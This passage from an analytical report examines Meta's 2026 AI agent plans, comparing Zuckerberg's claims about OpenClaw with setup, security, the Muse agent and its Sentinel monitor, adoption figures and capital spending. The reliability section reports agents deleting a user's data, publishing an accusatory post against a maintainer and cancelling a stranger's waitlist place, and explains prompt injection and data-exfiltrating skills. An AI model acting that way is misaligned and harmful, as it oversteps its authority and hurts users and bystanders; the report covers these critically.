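Press accounts gave further reasons to doubt the contrast. TheWrap's *Meta to Cut 10% of Staff as Company Centers AI Initiatives* cited a New York Times report that Zuckerberg expected AI to replace most people working in technology. That is a secondhand account of his private views, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told investors. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, reported that Zuckerberg admitted in June that Meta had "made mistakes" in an AI-driven reorganization expected to affect about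 20% of employees. Tangermann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff*, wrote that Zuckerberg had planned to replace employees with AI agents, but that the plan failed when Meta tried to carry it out. If Tangermann is right, Zuckerberg was attempting at Meta what he had criticized others for wanting.

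## How did Zuckerberg compare Meta's agents with OpenClaw, and was he right?

Zuckerberg explained Meta's personal agent partly by comparing it with the open-source agent OpenClaw. He told investors that OpenClaw gave an exciting idea of what agents could do but was too hard for most people to set up, and that Meta wanted to build a version for billions of people. He was right that OpenClaw was hard to set up, but many people who could have installed it had other reasons not to, including its security risks, which he did not mention.

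### How OpenClaw works

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It became popular in late January 2026 under the name Clawdbot, which Steinberger dropped after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In mid-February he joined OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). The foundation is an independent non-profit and no AI lab owns the software, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

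The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs on the user's computer or server and connects their chat apps to a language model of their choice. Suppose a parent wants to hear about important emails from their children's school, an example from OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0. The agent could handle it like this:

1. The parent types the request into Telegram, and the gateway receives it.
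2. The gateway sends the request to the language model, along with the agent's memory and a list of the tools it can use.
3. The model replies with an instruction to check the inbox every hour, which the gateway saves as a scheduled job.
4. Every hour, the gateway fetches the new emails and sends them to the model, which notices that some homework is due tomorrow.
5. The gateway sends the parent a reminder on Telegram.

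The agent keeps its memory in ordinary text files. One holds information about the user, another sets rules for the agent's behavior, and a "heartbeat" file specifies when the agent connects to which applications, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Both the user and the agent can edit these files. Users can also add skills, written procedures that the agent loads when it needs them. Early versions used either Claude Opus or Meta's Llama 3.3 by default.

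The gateway schedules the agent's work, so the agent can work overnight only if the computer stays on. Some enthusiasts bought a separate computer for the agent. Matt Schlicht, the founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, installed OpenClaw on a new Mac mini, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

### What Zuckerberg said on the call

Zuckerberg first mentioned other companies' agents while explaining to Justin Post why he would not give release dates. According to Meta's transcript, he said there were a lot of agents but not many "that I would want to give to my mother."

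Ross Sandler of Barclays returned to the remark in the next question. He mentioned OpenClaw and two products he considered more suitable for someone's mother, Poke and Meta's own Dreamer, and asked how such ideas were changing Zuckerberg's plans for Meta AI and for agents in general. Zuckerberg did not discuss Poke or Dreamer. He said OpenClaw and similar agents gave "a very exciting glimpse" of what should be possible, but were "pretty rough systems today."

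Zuckerberg said users had to install OpenClaw locally, open a terminal (a window for typing commands) and configure "a bunch of things." He guessed that between hundreds of thousands and a few million people could do that. Meta wanted to build a more polished version that "just works," with the infrastructure already in place, so that billions of people could use it.

Engadget reported that Zuckerberg called OpenClaw "pretty rough" to set up. In the transcript, he used the phrase for the systems themselves and said Meta's version should work "quite a bit better" as well as being easier to get. He was also criticizing their quality, then, though he spent more time on the setup.

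Steinberger had set himself the same test about ten weeks earlier. He wrote on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and next wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use." He thought this would take a much broader change, access to the latest models and "a lot more thought on how to do it safely." Zuckerberg did not mention safety in either of his answers, so Steinberger's account of what was missing was more complete. OpenAI, one of Meta's main competitors, had already hired OpenClaw's creator to build much the same product.

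Zuckerberg's praise for OpenClaw seems to have been sincere. In September, after users noticed that Meta's Muse agent resembled OpenClaw, even in some of its files, Meta's product chief Nat Friedman acknowledged that OpenClaw had strongly inspired Muse but said Meta had built it from scratch, according to Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026). He said Meta wanted to bring OpenClaw's user experience to billions of people, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026).

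### How hard was the setup?

According to OpenClaw's setup guide about two weeks after the call, a user could have a working chat in around five minutes. The user first needed Node.js, which runs JavaScript software, and an API key, a secret code that gives OpenClaw access to a company's model and lets the company bill for its use. They then entered four commands in a terminal. The first installed OpenClaw, the second started a wizard where they chose the model and entered the key, the third checked that the gateway was running, and the fourth opened a chat page in the browser.

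To use the agent from a phone, users also had to connect a chat app, for example by creating a Telegram bot. OpenClaw had an Android app, but according to its description on Similarweb, it worked only with a gateway already running on a computer.

Zuckerberg's description was therefore accurate, apart from his remark that people need to "install a computer locally." They could run OpenClaw on a laptop they already owned.

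A programmer can easily run four commands. Other people can copy them but may not know what to do if one fails, and the week of the call was a bad time to try. Problems began with the 24 April release and became obvious with another on 29 April, the day Zuckerberg spoke. Some installations got stuck repairing their plugins, and the connections to Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord got worse. In *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*, OpenClaw (2026) apologized and admitted that people had lost time.

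Other companies were already trying to make OpenClaw easier to use. In February, the founder of AI.com promoted a secure version that needed no technical skills, and the company ran a vague Super Bowl commercial. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the product looked like vaporware, because visitors could only reserve a username. By March, the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai had also announced services based on OpenClaw. Meta itself had bought Manus, a hosted agent. So an easy, hosted agent was not a new idea in April, and Meta's advantage would come mainly from the number of people who already used its apps.

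OpenClaw's developers agreed that setup was a problem. When they released version 2.0 on 30 August, they wrote that installation was the first thing they had needed to make easier. By November, a new user could start OpenClaw with one command and choose "Quick start," and Windows users could install an ordinary desktop app, according to OpenClaw's *Getting started*. OpenClaw could also use the computer's existing login for Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex instead of asking for an API key. This makes setup much quicker, but mostly for programmers, since few other people have those coding tools.

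### How many people used it?

The best-documented measure of OpenClaw's popularity is its number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. According to Panto, the total rose from about 245,000 in early March to 350,600 on 8 April. But stars are bookmarks, not a count of users, because many people star a project without installing it and others install it without starring it.

The only user figures are less reliable. *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, a secondhand compilation, gives 3.2 million monthly users and more than 500,000 installations, and attributes both to OpenClaw's blog. That would mean up to six users per installation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's advice of one user per gateway. OpenClaw also collects no usage data by default beyond a version check, so individual users would be difficult to count.

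Both figures still fall within Zuckerberg's range, though the range is wide enough that almost any plausible number would.

But Zuckerberg was estimating how many people could set up OpenClaw, and his figure is probably too low. The world has tens of millions of programmers, and nearly all of them could follow the guide. If OpenClaw had at most a few million users in April, most people who could install it had not done so, and difficulty with the terminal was not the reason. Some had presumably never heard of it or saw no use for it. Others doubted that it worked well or was safe.

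### Reliability and security

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, tried OpenClaw in January and gave it up within days. He wrote that the promise of an agent working around the clock "turned out to be a mirage," and that the software was unsafe without serious technical expertise and oversight. An easier installation would not have fixed either problem for him.

Several users' agents also did things that their owners probably never intended:

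- An agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works at Meta, deleted some of her data, as Axios recalled when the Muse agent came out.
- In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library, rejected a code change from what appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The agent responded by publishing a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison's *4 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026).
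- In August, an agent working for an Australian gym user canceled a stranger's place on a waiting list, which moved its own user up from fourth to third. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) quotes the agent's cheerful report of what it had done.

These are individual cases, and nobody knows how common they are. Yue's agent harmed its own user, while the other two harmed people who had never agreed to deal with an agent. The gym agent was arguably doing what its user wanted, but in a way that most people would consider wrong.

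Attackers can also target an agent that reads email and websites through prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the content it reads. Skills carry a similar risk because anyone can write them. Researchers at Cisco tested a skill that sent data out without the user's knowledge. In March, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies and banks over such concerns.

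OpenClaw's developers acknowledge in their security guide that "there is no 'perfectly secure' setup," and they advise users to start with the least access that still works. By default, however, the agent can run commands on the user's computer without asking first, which the developers defend as a deliberate choice for a single, trusted user. Stricter settings can block access to commands and files, but the agent can then do far less.

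The developers also provide a command that checks an installation for dangerous settings, and in February they announced a partnership with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make skills safer. But they usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attacker also gets past one of OpenClaw's security barriers, such as a login or a restriction on tools. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it does little for a user whose agent has been tricked into forwarding a private email using access it was supposed to have.

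So a user can get OpenClaw running in the five minutes the setup guide describes, but making it reasonably safe takes longer and requires more knowledge. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who did not know how to use a command line. The difficult setup therefore gave some protection, because it kept out the people least likely to notice when something went wrong. Meta planned to remove that obstacle, so it would have to make its agent safe for people who would never read a security guide.

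Hosting solves part of this problem. An agent that runs on a company's servers, as the Muse agent does, cannot delete files on the user's laptop unless the user connects the laptop to it. But it can still delete the user's email or send money to the wrong person, and it still has to read messages from strangers.

### Local and hosted agents compared

Zuckerberg treated hosting mainly as a convenience, but it also changes who controls the agent.

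| | OpenClaw on the user's own computer | An agent on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | The user keeps the memory and chat logs, but the model's provider receives whatever the model reads | The company |
| Who can inspect or change the software? | Anyone | The company, which decides what users can see and adjust |
| Who pays for computing? | The user | The company, which then has to earn the money back |
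| Who deals with errors? | Mostly the user | The company can fix them for everyone, but its terms may limit what it owes |

Privacy is the main argument for a local agent. Steinberger wrote that the foundation would remain a place for people who "want a way to own their data," and the announcement of version 2.0 said that OpenClaw was not asking users to trust any one company or model. Privacy matters especially with an advertising company like Meta, which could learn a great deal about people from their email and errands.

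But OpenClaw is less private than it sounds. If the user chooses Claude or GPT, the emails the agent reads go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Users can avoid this by running a model on their own computer, but the developers recommend the strongest model available for both quality and security, and few home computers can run one. The chat logs are stored on the user's disk, where any program with access to the files can read them. A large company can probably protect its servers better than most people protect their laptops, though its servers are also a more attractive target.

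OpenClaw's license also lets anyone read and modify the code, so users don't have to depend on its developers. They can also switch to another model if the provider raises its prices. When the April releases caused trouble, some users went back to an older version. Users of a hosted agent usually cannot do that and have to wait for the company to fix the problem. But the company can fix it for everyone at once, including people who would never have installed the update themselves.

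Computing costs favor hosted agents, at least for casual users. OpenClaw is free, but its users often have to pay for the model it runs on. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, so they had to pay for each use. The research brief compares a $200 monthly subscription with more than $1,000 for equivalent use, a fivefold increase, although it also includes figures of up to 50 times. OpenClaw 2.0 can use existing ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, so the rules seem to have relaxed since then. Still, an agent that runs day and night is expensive, and OpenClaw's users can't always predict the bill.

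A company that offers an agent for free still has to pay for the computing. If an agent used just $1 of computing per person per month, a billion users would cost Meta $12 billion a year. Zuckerberg expected some people to pay a lot for "premium or high compute versions," and Li mentioned commissions on purchases as another possible source of revenue. Commissions would give Meta a reason to have the agent recommend whatever pays Meta the most. OpenClaw's foundation has no paid version and nothing to gain from what the agent buys.

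Responsibility for errors is the hardest to compare, because the law on agents is unsettled. OpenClaw's license disclaims any warranty, and its security guide assumes that the person running the agent is in charge, so someone whose OpenClaw agent deletes their email has little chance of getting compensation. Meta's users would at least have a company to complain to, and regulators would have one to investigate. The difference matters even more to people like Shambaugh, who may not know whose agent attacked them, because a company that hosts an agent knows which account it belongs to and can shut it off.

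## Did the agents Meta released match the April description?

Meta launched the Muse agent on 8 September 2026. In April, Zuckerberg had promised an agent that anyone could use, that would work on a person's goals day and night, and that would reach hundreds of millions of people and then billions. The Muse agent is easy to use and can keep working while its user sleeps. But its most common use is shopping, and only a little over 10 million people had set it up by late October. The business agent was serving more than a million businesses a week by July, though the best evidence that it works well comes from a single car rental company.

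### How the Muse agent works

At first, only adults in the US could use the Muse agent, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). They could message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Most of what people need is free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. The two subscriptions cost $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios, which Constantin (2026) cited in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

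Zuckerberg later said that the agent had gone from an idea on a whiteboard to a finished product in about eight months, according to an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the October earnings call (东方财富网, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会*, 2026). Counting back eight months from September puts the start around January, so the project was about half done when he described it to investors in April.

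Each user gets a virtual machine in the cloud, which holds the agent, a web browser and the user's data. Other people's agents cannot access this machine. The agent can browse websites, fill in forms and negotiate, for example to lower a bill or get more for a used car. It keeps working after the user closes the app and, unlike OpenClaw, does not need a home computer to be left on.

A second AI agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as the Muse agent but separately from it. Nothing the Muse agent does reaches the internet until Sentinel approves it. According to Constantin, Sentinel treats reading and writing differently, grants permissions for a limited time, lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before allowing anything consequential. Users also decide what the Muse agent may do with each service, so they can let it read their email but not send any. Passwords and card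 details are stored separately, and the agent can use them without seeing them. Users can also see a record of everything the agent has done and plans to do.

These precautions go well beyond OpenClaw's defaults, which let the agent run commands without asking. An attacker who hides instructions in an email now has to fool the agent, then Sentinel, and, for sensitive actions, the user. But Sentinel can make mistakes, especially when a harmful action looks like an ordinary one. The first Muse Spark resisted prompt injections poorly in Meta's own test, and the launch announcement included no comparable figure for the new model and Sentinel together.

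### A purchase from start to finish

One of Meta's promotional images shows the agent offering to order Halloween costumes. Based on the steps Meta describes, such an order could go like this for Ben, an invented father of two:

1. Ben asks the agent on WhatsApp for a pirate costume and a witch costume, for no more than $80 in total, by 29 October.
2. The agent remembers the children's sizes from an earlier chat and opens several shops in its browser. Sentinel allows this because looking at products is low-risk. Ben closes the app.
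3. The agent finds both costumes at one shop for $74 and fills in the order form.
4. Before paying, it sends Ben the details and waits. He approves the order an hour later.
5. Link, a payment service built by Stripe, creates a card number that works only once, so the shop never sees Ben's real card.
6. The agent adds the purchase to its record and messages Ben again if something changes, such as the delivery date. If a costume arrives damaged, Link's purchase protection may cover it.

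Ben's approval in step 4 stops the agent from buying something he doesn't want, but he still won't know whether he got a good deal. If the agent followed a hidden instruction on the shop's page to pick the more expensive pirate costume, the total would still be under $80, and Ben would have no reason to object. He also has to read each request before approving it, and someone who gets several a day may stop reading them.

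### Advertising and privacy

The agent may read a person's email, calendar and purchases, and it belongs to an advertising company. Meta promised not to share users' conversations with the agent, or the data on their virtual machines, with its ad systems. Constantin reported that the product carries no ads. Users can tell the agent to forget things and disconnect a service at any time. They can also opt out of having Meta train its models on their interactions, which implies that Meta may otherwise do so.

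Constantin called the advertising promise "a policy rather than a property of the system." Meta could change the policy, or an employee could break it, as long as the company has the technical means to read the data. Meta plans to address this with the Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the entire virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. The company announced it for later in 2026, and on 21 October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg still described it as a future product.

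According to the Chinese translation, he also told investors on that call that people could connect the agent to Meta's other apps to make their content and ads more personal. The connection is optional, so it doesn't break the September promise. But he brought it up while explaining how the agent would make money, and how much it matters will depend largely on how hard Meta pushes people to turn it on.

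Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The fee gives Meta a reason to steer Ben toward shops that pay it.

Some reviewers objected to the basic idea. In *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, Grush (2026) liked the idea of AI that works quietly in the background, but argued that deeper control over people's apps gives an agent more chances to make mistakes and cause security problems. Grush found AI hard to trust in general, and Meta's agent especially so. Jonathan Bell's *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (2026), in the design magazine Wallpaper*, presented the agent as part of a more "intrusive" generation of the technology.

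Meta's answer to worries like these is the agent's design, with its separate machines, permissions and records. In October, Zuckerberg said email and calendar were among the most common services people connected, and that this showed how important the secure virtual machine was. It shows that many people are willing to give the agent access. But he gave no figures on how often the agent leaks or misuses what it reads, which people would need to judge whether giving it access is wise.

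### Is it easy enough for anyone?

Two reviewers who tried the agent found it easy to start using. Karissa Bell tested it for a few days for Engadget and reported "very little learning curve" in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (2026). Radochia, who had been slow to warm to AI, wrote in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026) that the app put users at ease right away and that they didn't need to watch a video about writing prompts. Radochia recommended it as the first stop for people new to AI. Both write about technology for a living, so they aren't typical users, but neither described anything like OpenClaw's terminal commands and API keys.

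In April, Zuckerberg also wanted an agent that "just works," which means it has to be reliable as well as easy to start using. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he complained that existing agents could seem magical at first, "but then maybe it breaks down over time," a problem reviewers can't test for in a week.

Early verdicts on Muse's usefulness varied widely. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) described how one writer gave the agent email, credit cards, health data and family logistics to handle. As the headline indicates, it did not manage everything, but the article said it had been received more warmly than Meta's earlier AI products. In TechRadar, Moore's *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* (2026) dismissed it as the work of "people who don't do real work," while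 *I gave Muse access to my personal data* concluded that personal agents would probably change the world.

These are individual impressions. A better test would give the agent several hundred ordinary tasks and count how many it finished correctly, how many it abandoned, and how many it got wrong without telling the user. The last number matters most for an agent that works unsupervised.

### Goals or errands?

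Zuckerberg's April examples, such as health and careers, were ambitious, and the product has the features such goals need. It makes a plan, remembers details mentioned only once, works on the plan by itself and makes suggestions without being asked. Meta's examples include adjusting a training plan as the rest of a person's life changes.

So far, people seem to use it for smaller things. Zuckerberg said in October that shopping was the most common use, with more than a quarter of users doing it, and that the most common connections after shopping were for personal productivity, email and calendars. The average purchase was over $200, and in the first week Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits. According to the Chinese summary of the call, the average includes travel, so a typical purchase may be much smaller. For example, nine $50 orders and one $1,700 trip would average $215.

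An agent that handles the several steps of buying costumes well saves time, but the task ends with a delivery after an hour or a few days. Someone who wants to change careers needs an agent that is still useful after six months, and the product had been out for only six weeks when Zuckerberg gave these figures. He did not say how many people had given it a goal lasting months. The agent's abilities match the April description, but it is too early to tell whether people will use it for such long-term goals.

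### How many people use it?

Meta and the press have measured the agent's popularity in several ways that are easy to confuse. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported two weekly figures from Meta's internal data, and *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) added a download figure. The October numbers come from Zuckerberg, except for the last row of the table, which is the product of two of them.

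| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 October | Over 3 million | People who gave the agent at least one prompt in a week |
| Around the same time | Over 4 million | People who used it in any way in a week |
| By 1 October | Over 5 million | Downloads of the app |
| 21 October | Over 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set it up |
| 21 October | About 2.5 million | People who used it on a given day (25% of 10 million) |

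The first two rows show that about a million people a week used the agent without giving it a prompt, perhaps by reading a message it had sent them. If Meta's daily figure also includes these people, fewer than 2.5 million people gave it a prompt each day.

These are strong numbers for a six-week-old app available in two countries. Hutchinson cited data showing that only 23 apps had ever reached the early October level of uptake. Around 3% of adults in the US and Canada had set up the agent, and Zuckerberg said it had been first in the App Store almost every day. Some reports got details wrong. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gave the 10 million figure correctly but wrongly dated the launch to August.

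Zuckerberg also said that the share of people using the agent daily was more than twice what Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had started with, and that retention among the earliest adopters seemed to improve over time. Almost any app would show some of that improvement, because the least interested people leave first. The earliest adopters are also unlikely to resemble later users.

The Muse agent has made very little progress toward the ambition Meta described in April. It has roughly 2.5 million daily users, while about 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day.

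### Beyond the US

The October figures already included Canada. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announced the agent's release in the European Union, with examples such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps. The EU has about 450 million people, more than the US and Canada combined, so the launch more than doubles the agent's potential market. The agent is also subject to stricter privacy law there, and regulators can ask how Meta handles emails that users receive from people who never signed up.

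Even if everyone in the US, Canada and the EU used the agent, it would have fewer than 900 million users. To reach billions, Meta has to offer it in countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, where WhatsApp is popular but people have less money to spend. Computing costs make that difficult. 东方财富网 reported in October that the agent was expensive to run and that Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. Zuckerberg expected to use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year. If he is right and use per person stayed the same, serving 100 million people would cost no more than serving 10 million does now.

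### The business agent after April

Meta made its business agent available worldwide on WhatsApp and Messenger in the second quarter, under the new name Meta Business Agent, and began adding it to Instagram. In July, Zuckerberg said more than 1 million businesses were using it every week to talk to customers or complete sales.

The number of businesses using the agent cannot be combined with the April figure of 10 million conversations a week to show a trend, because a bakery that answers one question and an airline that answers 50,000 each count as one business. The number of businesses could have grown while conversations fell, or the reverse. Dividing conversations by businesses gives ten weekly conversations per business, but the result is meaningless because the figures come from different months and the agent reached many new countries in between.

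Susan Li gave better evidence of what the agent can do. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations, used it to handle entire bookings on WhatsApp, from choosing the car to paying. Returning customers could book in as few as three messages. Movida reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp over one month than in the same period a year earlier, and the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help.

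So the agent can complete sales, which the April count of conversations could not show. The 44% figure is harder to interpret. Some customers may have booked on WhatsApp instead of on Movida's website, and those bookings would not have added to total rentals. WhatsApp bookings might also have grown without the agent. A fairer test would be to offer the agent to a random half of customers and compare total rentals between the two groups. Cases counted as "resolved" may also include customers who gave up. Meta had an incentive to choose a success story, and a small shop with no live stock list would probably see weaker results.

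The July product mostly served existing customers and did little to find new ones, which Zuckerberg had also promised. He said it would soon suggest ways for a business to grow, and he eventually wanted it to become a "business-in-a-box" service that could help someone start and run a company.

Meta focused more on larger companies from July, when it introduced a platform where they could build their own business agents for WhatsApp, set rules for them and measure the results. On 28 September, it started the Meta Enterprise Platform to help businesses use AI to grow, and announced that Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join as its head (Meta, 2026). Despite the similar name, this is much broader than the July platform. In October, Zuckerberg linked it to selling access to Meta's models and other services for companies. He reasoned that training a model is a large fixed cost, so Meta should sell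 as much profitable use of it as it can. He had admitted in July that serving such customers would be "somewhat of a new muscle" for Meta.

The network in which personal and business agents deal with each other remained a long-term goal. 东方财富网 reported that Meta had worked with others in the industry on an open protocol, a shared set of rules that would let agents from different companies interact. Ben's agent can already order from a shop's website, but neither Zuckerberg nor Li has said how often the Muse agent buys from a business agent.

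### Billions of agents in five years?

On the July call, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether ordinary consumers would catch up with what AI can do. Zuckerberg replied that it was "extremely unlikely" that in five years billions of people would not have a personal agent that understood their goals and worked for them around the clock.

His forecast is almost impossible to disprove if taken literally, because he offered five years as an example and added "or whatever period of time you want." It also covers agents from any company, so it could come true even if Meta's agent failed. He said it was "almost inevitable that someone does" it and argued that Meta was well placed because it already builds products for billions of people.

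In its most testable form, the forecast is that at least 2 billion people will have such an agent by July 2031. To get there alone from its 10 million users in October 2026, the Muse agent would have to grow 200-fold in four and three-quarter years, or about threefold every year. It would need around 30 million users in October 2027 and 90 million a year later. Starting from its 2.5 million daily users, it would have to grow about fourfold a year. Many successful apps have grown that fast early on, but few have kept it up for almost five years. The target is easier to reach because rivals' agents also count towards it.

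The number of people who have an agent would be weak evidence for the forecast, because Apple or Google could put one on every new phone and billions of people would own one they never used. A better measure would be how many people had an agent finish a multi-step task for them in the past week, especially one it worked on while they did something else. The forecast would look stronger if that number kept tripling, if people in poorer countries began using agents this way too, and if users began giving their agents goals that last for months.

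The forecast would look weaker if growth stalled once the enthusiasts had signed up, or if most people kept using AI only to answer questions. A serious security failure could also weaken it by making people unwilling to connect their email and bank accounts. Computing power is another limit. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta was building enough over the next few years to serve more than 1 billion users of its agent, but the forecast requires at least 2 billion.

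## How much did Meta plan to spend in 2026, and why did the figure rise?

Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure by $10 billion at both ends of the range, from $115-135 billion to $125-145 billion. It had spent $72.22 billion in 2025, so spending would rise by 73% at the bottom of the new range and double at the top. Agents that work around the clock for a billion people would need far more computing power than Meta had in April, and that power was getting more expensive.

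In its press release, Meta attributed the revision to "higher component pricing this year" and, to a lesser extent, to additional data center costs for capacity in later years. On the call, Zuckerberg singled out memory prices. If these reasons account for the whole increase, the extra $10 billion would buy almost no additional computing power in 2026.

### Why memory cost more

An AI chip can only calculate as fast as its memory supplies it with data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. The rest of the server also needs large amounts of ordinary memory.

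Memory had become more expensive mainly because of the AI boom, though Zuckerberg did not explain the increase. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's working memory, and a new factory takes years to build. High-bandwidth memory also uses more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so when manufacturers switch production to it, ordinary memory becomes scarcer and its price rises, even for buyers who have nothing to do with AI. Large customers make the shortage worse by ordering early, as Meta did. Li said the company was "striking deals throughout the supply chain" to secure components for future capacity.

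Suppose a company plans to buy 1,000 servers at $100,000 each, and memory accounts for $20,000 of that price. If memory doubles in price, each server costs $120,000 and the company needs $120 million instead of $100 million. Its capital spending rises 20% for the same number of servers. If it keeps to the original budget, it can buy only 833.

Meta did not say how much of the $10 billion increase came from higher prices. If $7 billion did, the other $3 billion would have gone toward data centers that open later. To explain that $7 billion, memory prices would have had to rise 56% above what Meta had assumed, if memory had made up a tenth of the January range's $125 billion midpoint.

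Higher prices explain the April revision much better than they explain the size of the budget. The midpoint of the April range was $63 billion above Meta's 2025 capex, and $53 billion of that was already in the January forecast. Some of the $53 billion may reflect price increases that Meta expected. But in January Meta attributed the growth to its AI lab and its core business, so most of it probably came from a decision to build more.

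### What the money buys

Meta spends its capex on servers, data centers and network equipment. Zuckerberg told investors that the company was installing new Nvidia systems, "significant amounts" of AMD chips, and more than 1 gigawatt of custom chips it was developing with Broadcom.

A gigawatt of electrical power is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies measure their AI hardware in gigawatts because electricity often limits how many chips they can run. But gigawatts are an imprecise measure of computing power, because a newer chip can do more calculations with the same electricity. Zuckerberg gave no comparable figure for the Nvidia or AMD chips, so investors could not tell what share of the total the custom chips would supply.

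Meta can design a custom chip around its own work, such as ranking posts and ads, and leave out features it doesn't need. It also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. But a chip designed for today's models may suit the next generation badly, while Nvidia's chips can run almost anything. Buying from several suppliers gives Meta some bargaining power, but not over memory, which all of these chips need.

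Zuckerberg presented the mix of chips as part of Meta Compute, Meta's initiative for building computing capacity. According to Meta's transcript, one of the initiative's main goals is to lead the industry in building efficiently, which he expected to become a strategic advantage. He gave no cost per chip or per gigawatt for comparing Meta with its competitors.

### Training and inference

Meta uses this equipment both to train models and to run them. Training a model may take thousands of chips several months, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use it. The cost of inference, or running the model, rises with every request, and an agent that works through the night makes far more requests than a person who asks an assistant one question.

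Meta's ad system shows that inference can be expensive even without agents. Li told Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan that Meta had trained large ad models such as GEM, but that running them for every ad would have cost too much. They were also too slow, because Meta has to choose an ad within milliseconds. Meta therefore used the large models to train smaller ones, which chose the ads.

In the second half of 2025, Meta began directly using a much larger model, the Adaptive Ranking Model, which works at a scale of a trillion parameters. Meta designed it together with the chips so that it could still respond in under a second. The system uses the models that need more computation only when a sale or other result seems likely. For example, it may use them for a person who has been comparing tents all week, but not for someone scrolling past a tent ad for the first time.

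Meta can also move computing power between uses. In October, it said it could divide its capacity among training, its core business and new products, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*. It also planned to run the Muse agent at lower cost by making better use of off-peak hours, since the agent's overnight jobs can wait until fewer people are using Instagram.

### Did Meta keep underestimating its needs?

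Li told Mark Shmulik of Bernstein that Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs" even while adding capacity quickly. She said AI had kept advancing, Meta's teams kept finding new projects, and employees now had compelling uses for AI in their own work.

Meta's earlier forecasts support her account. Its July 2025 outlook pointed to about $105 billion of capex in 2026. Three months later, Meta (2025) reported that its needs had grown meaningfully, "including versus our expectations last quarter," and said that capex growth in 2026 would be "notably larger." By January, the low end of its forecast was $115 billion. Analysts had also expected less, with Newsday reporting in October 2025 that they were forecasting $97 billion for 2026. The article called this expenses, but Meta's expenses had already reached $82.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so the analysts almost certainly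 meant capex.

Some of these "needs" came from Meta's teams thinking of new projects before any customer had asked for the results, and its forecasts rose partly because it kept deciding to do more. In April its personal agent was unreleased and Business AI was mostly free, so Meta could not point to paying users who were waiting for capacity. The April revision is also poor evidence for Li's point, because Meta attributed it mostly to higher prices.

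### Spending by quarter

After spending $19.84 billion in the first quarter, Meta would have to spend much faster for the rest of the year to reach its new forecast:

$125 billion − $19.84 billion = $105.16 billion, or $35.1 billion a quarter

$145 billion − $19.84 billion = $125.16 billion, or $41.7 billion a quarter

That is about twice the first-quarter rate. Meta had already planned most of the acceleration, since its January range would have required spending $32-38 billion a quarter.

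The table compares actual spending with the year before. The first-half figures come from Meta's results releases, the third-quarter total from *Meta大涨！Q3营收超预期，上调AI资本开支，拟发行无投票权新股* (杨), and the comparison with 2025 from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The last row shows what remains of the annual figures.

| Quarter | Capex in 2026 | Capex in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
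| First | $19.84 billion | $13.69 billion | +45% |
| Second | $31.08 billion | $17.01 billion | +83% |
| Third | $34.91 billion | $19.4 billion | +80% |
| Fourth | $49-59 billion, if Meta meets its October forecast | $22.1 billion | More than +120% |

Meta's spending in the second and third quarters was slightly below the lower of the two rates that its April forecast implied. But it raised the bottom of its range when it reported each quarter's results, leaving more of the spending for the end of the year. By October it had spent $85.8 billion. To reach even the bottom of its forecast, it would have to spend 41% more in the fourth quarter than in the third.

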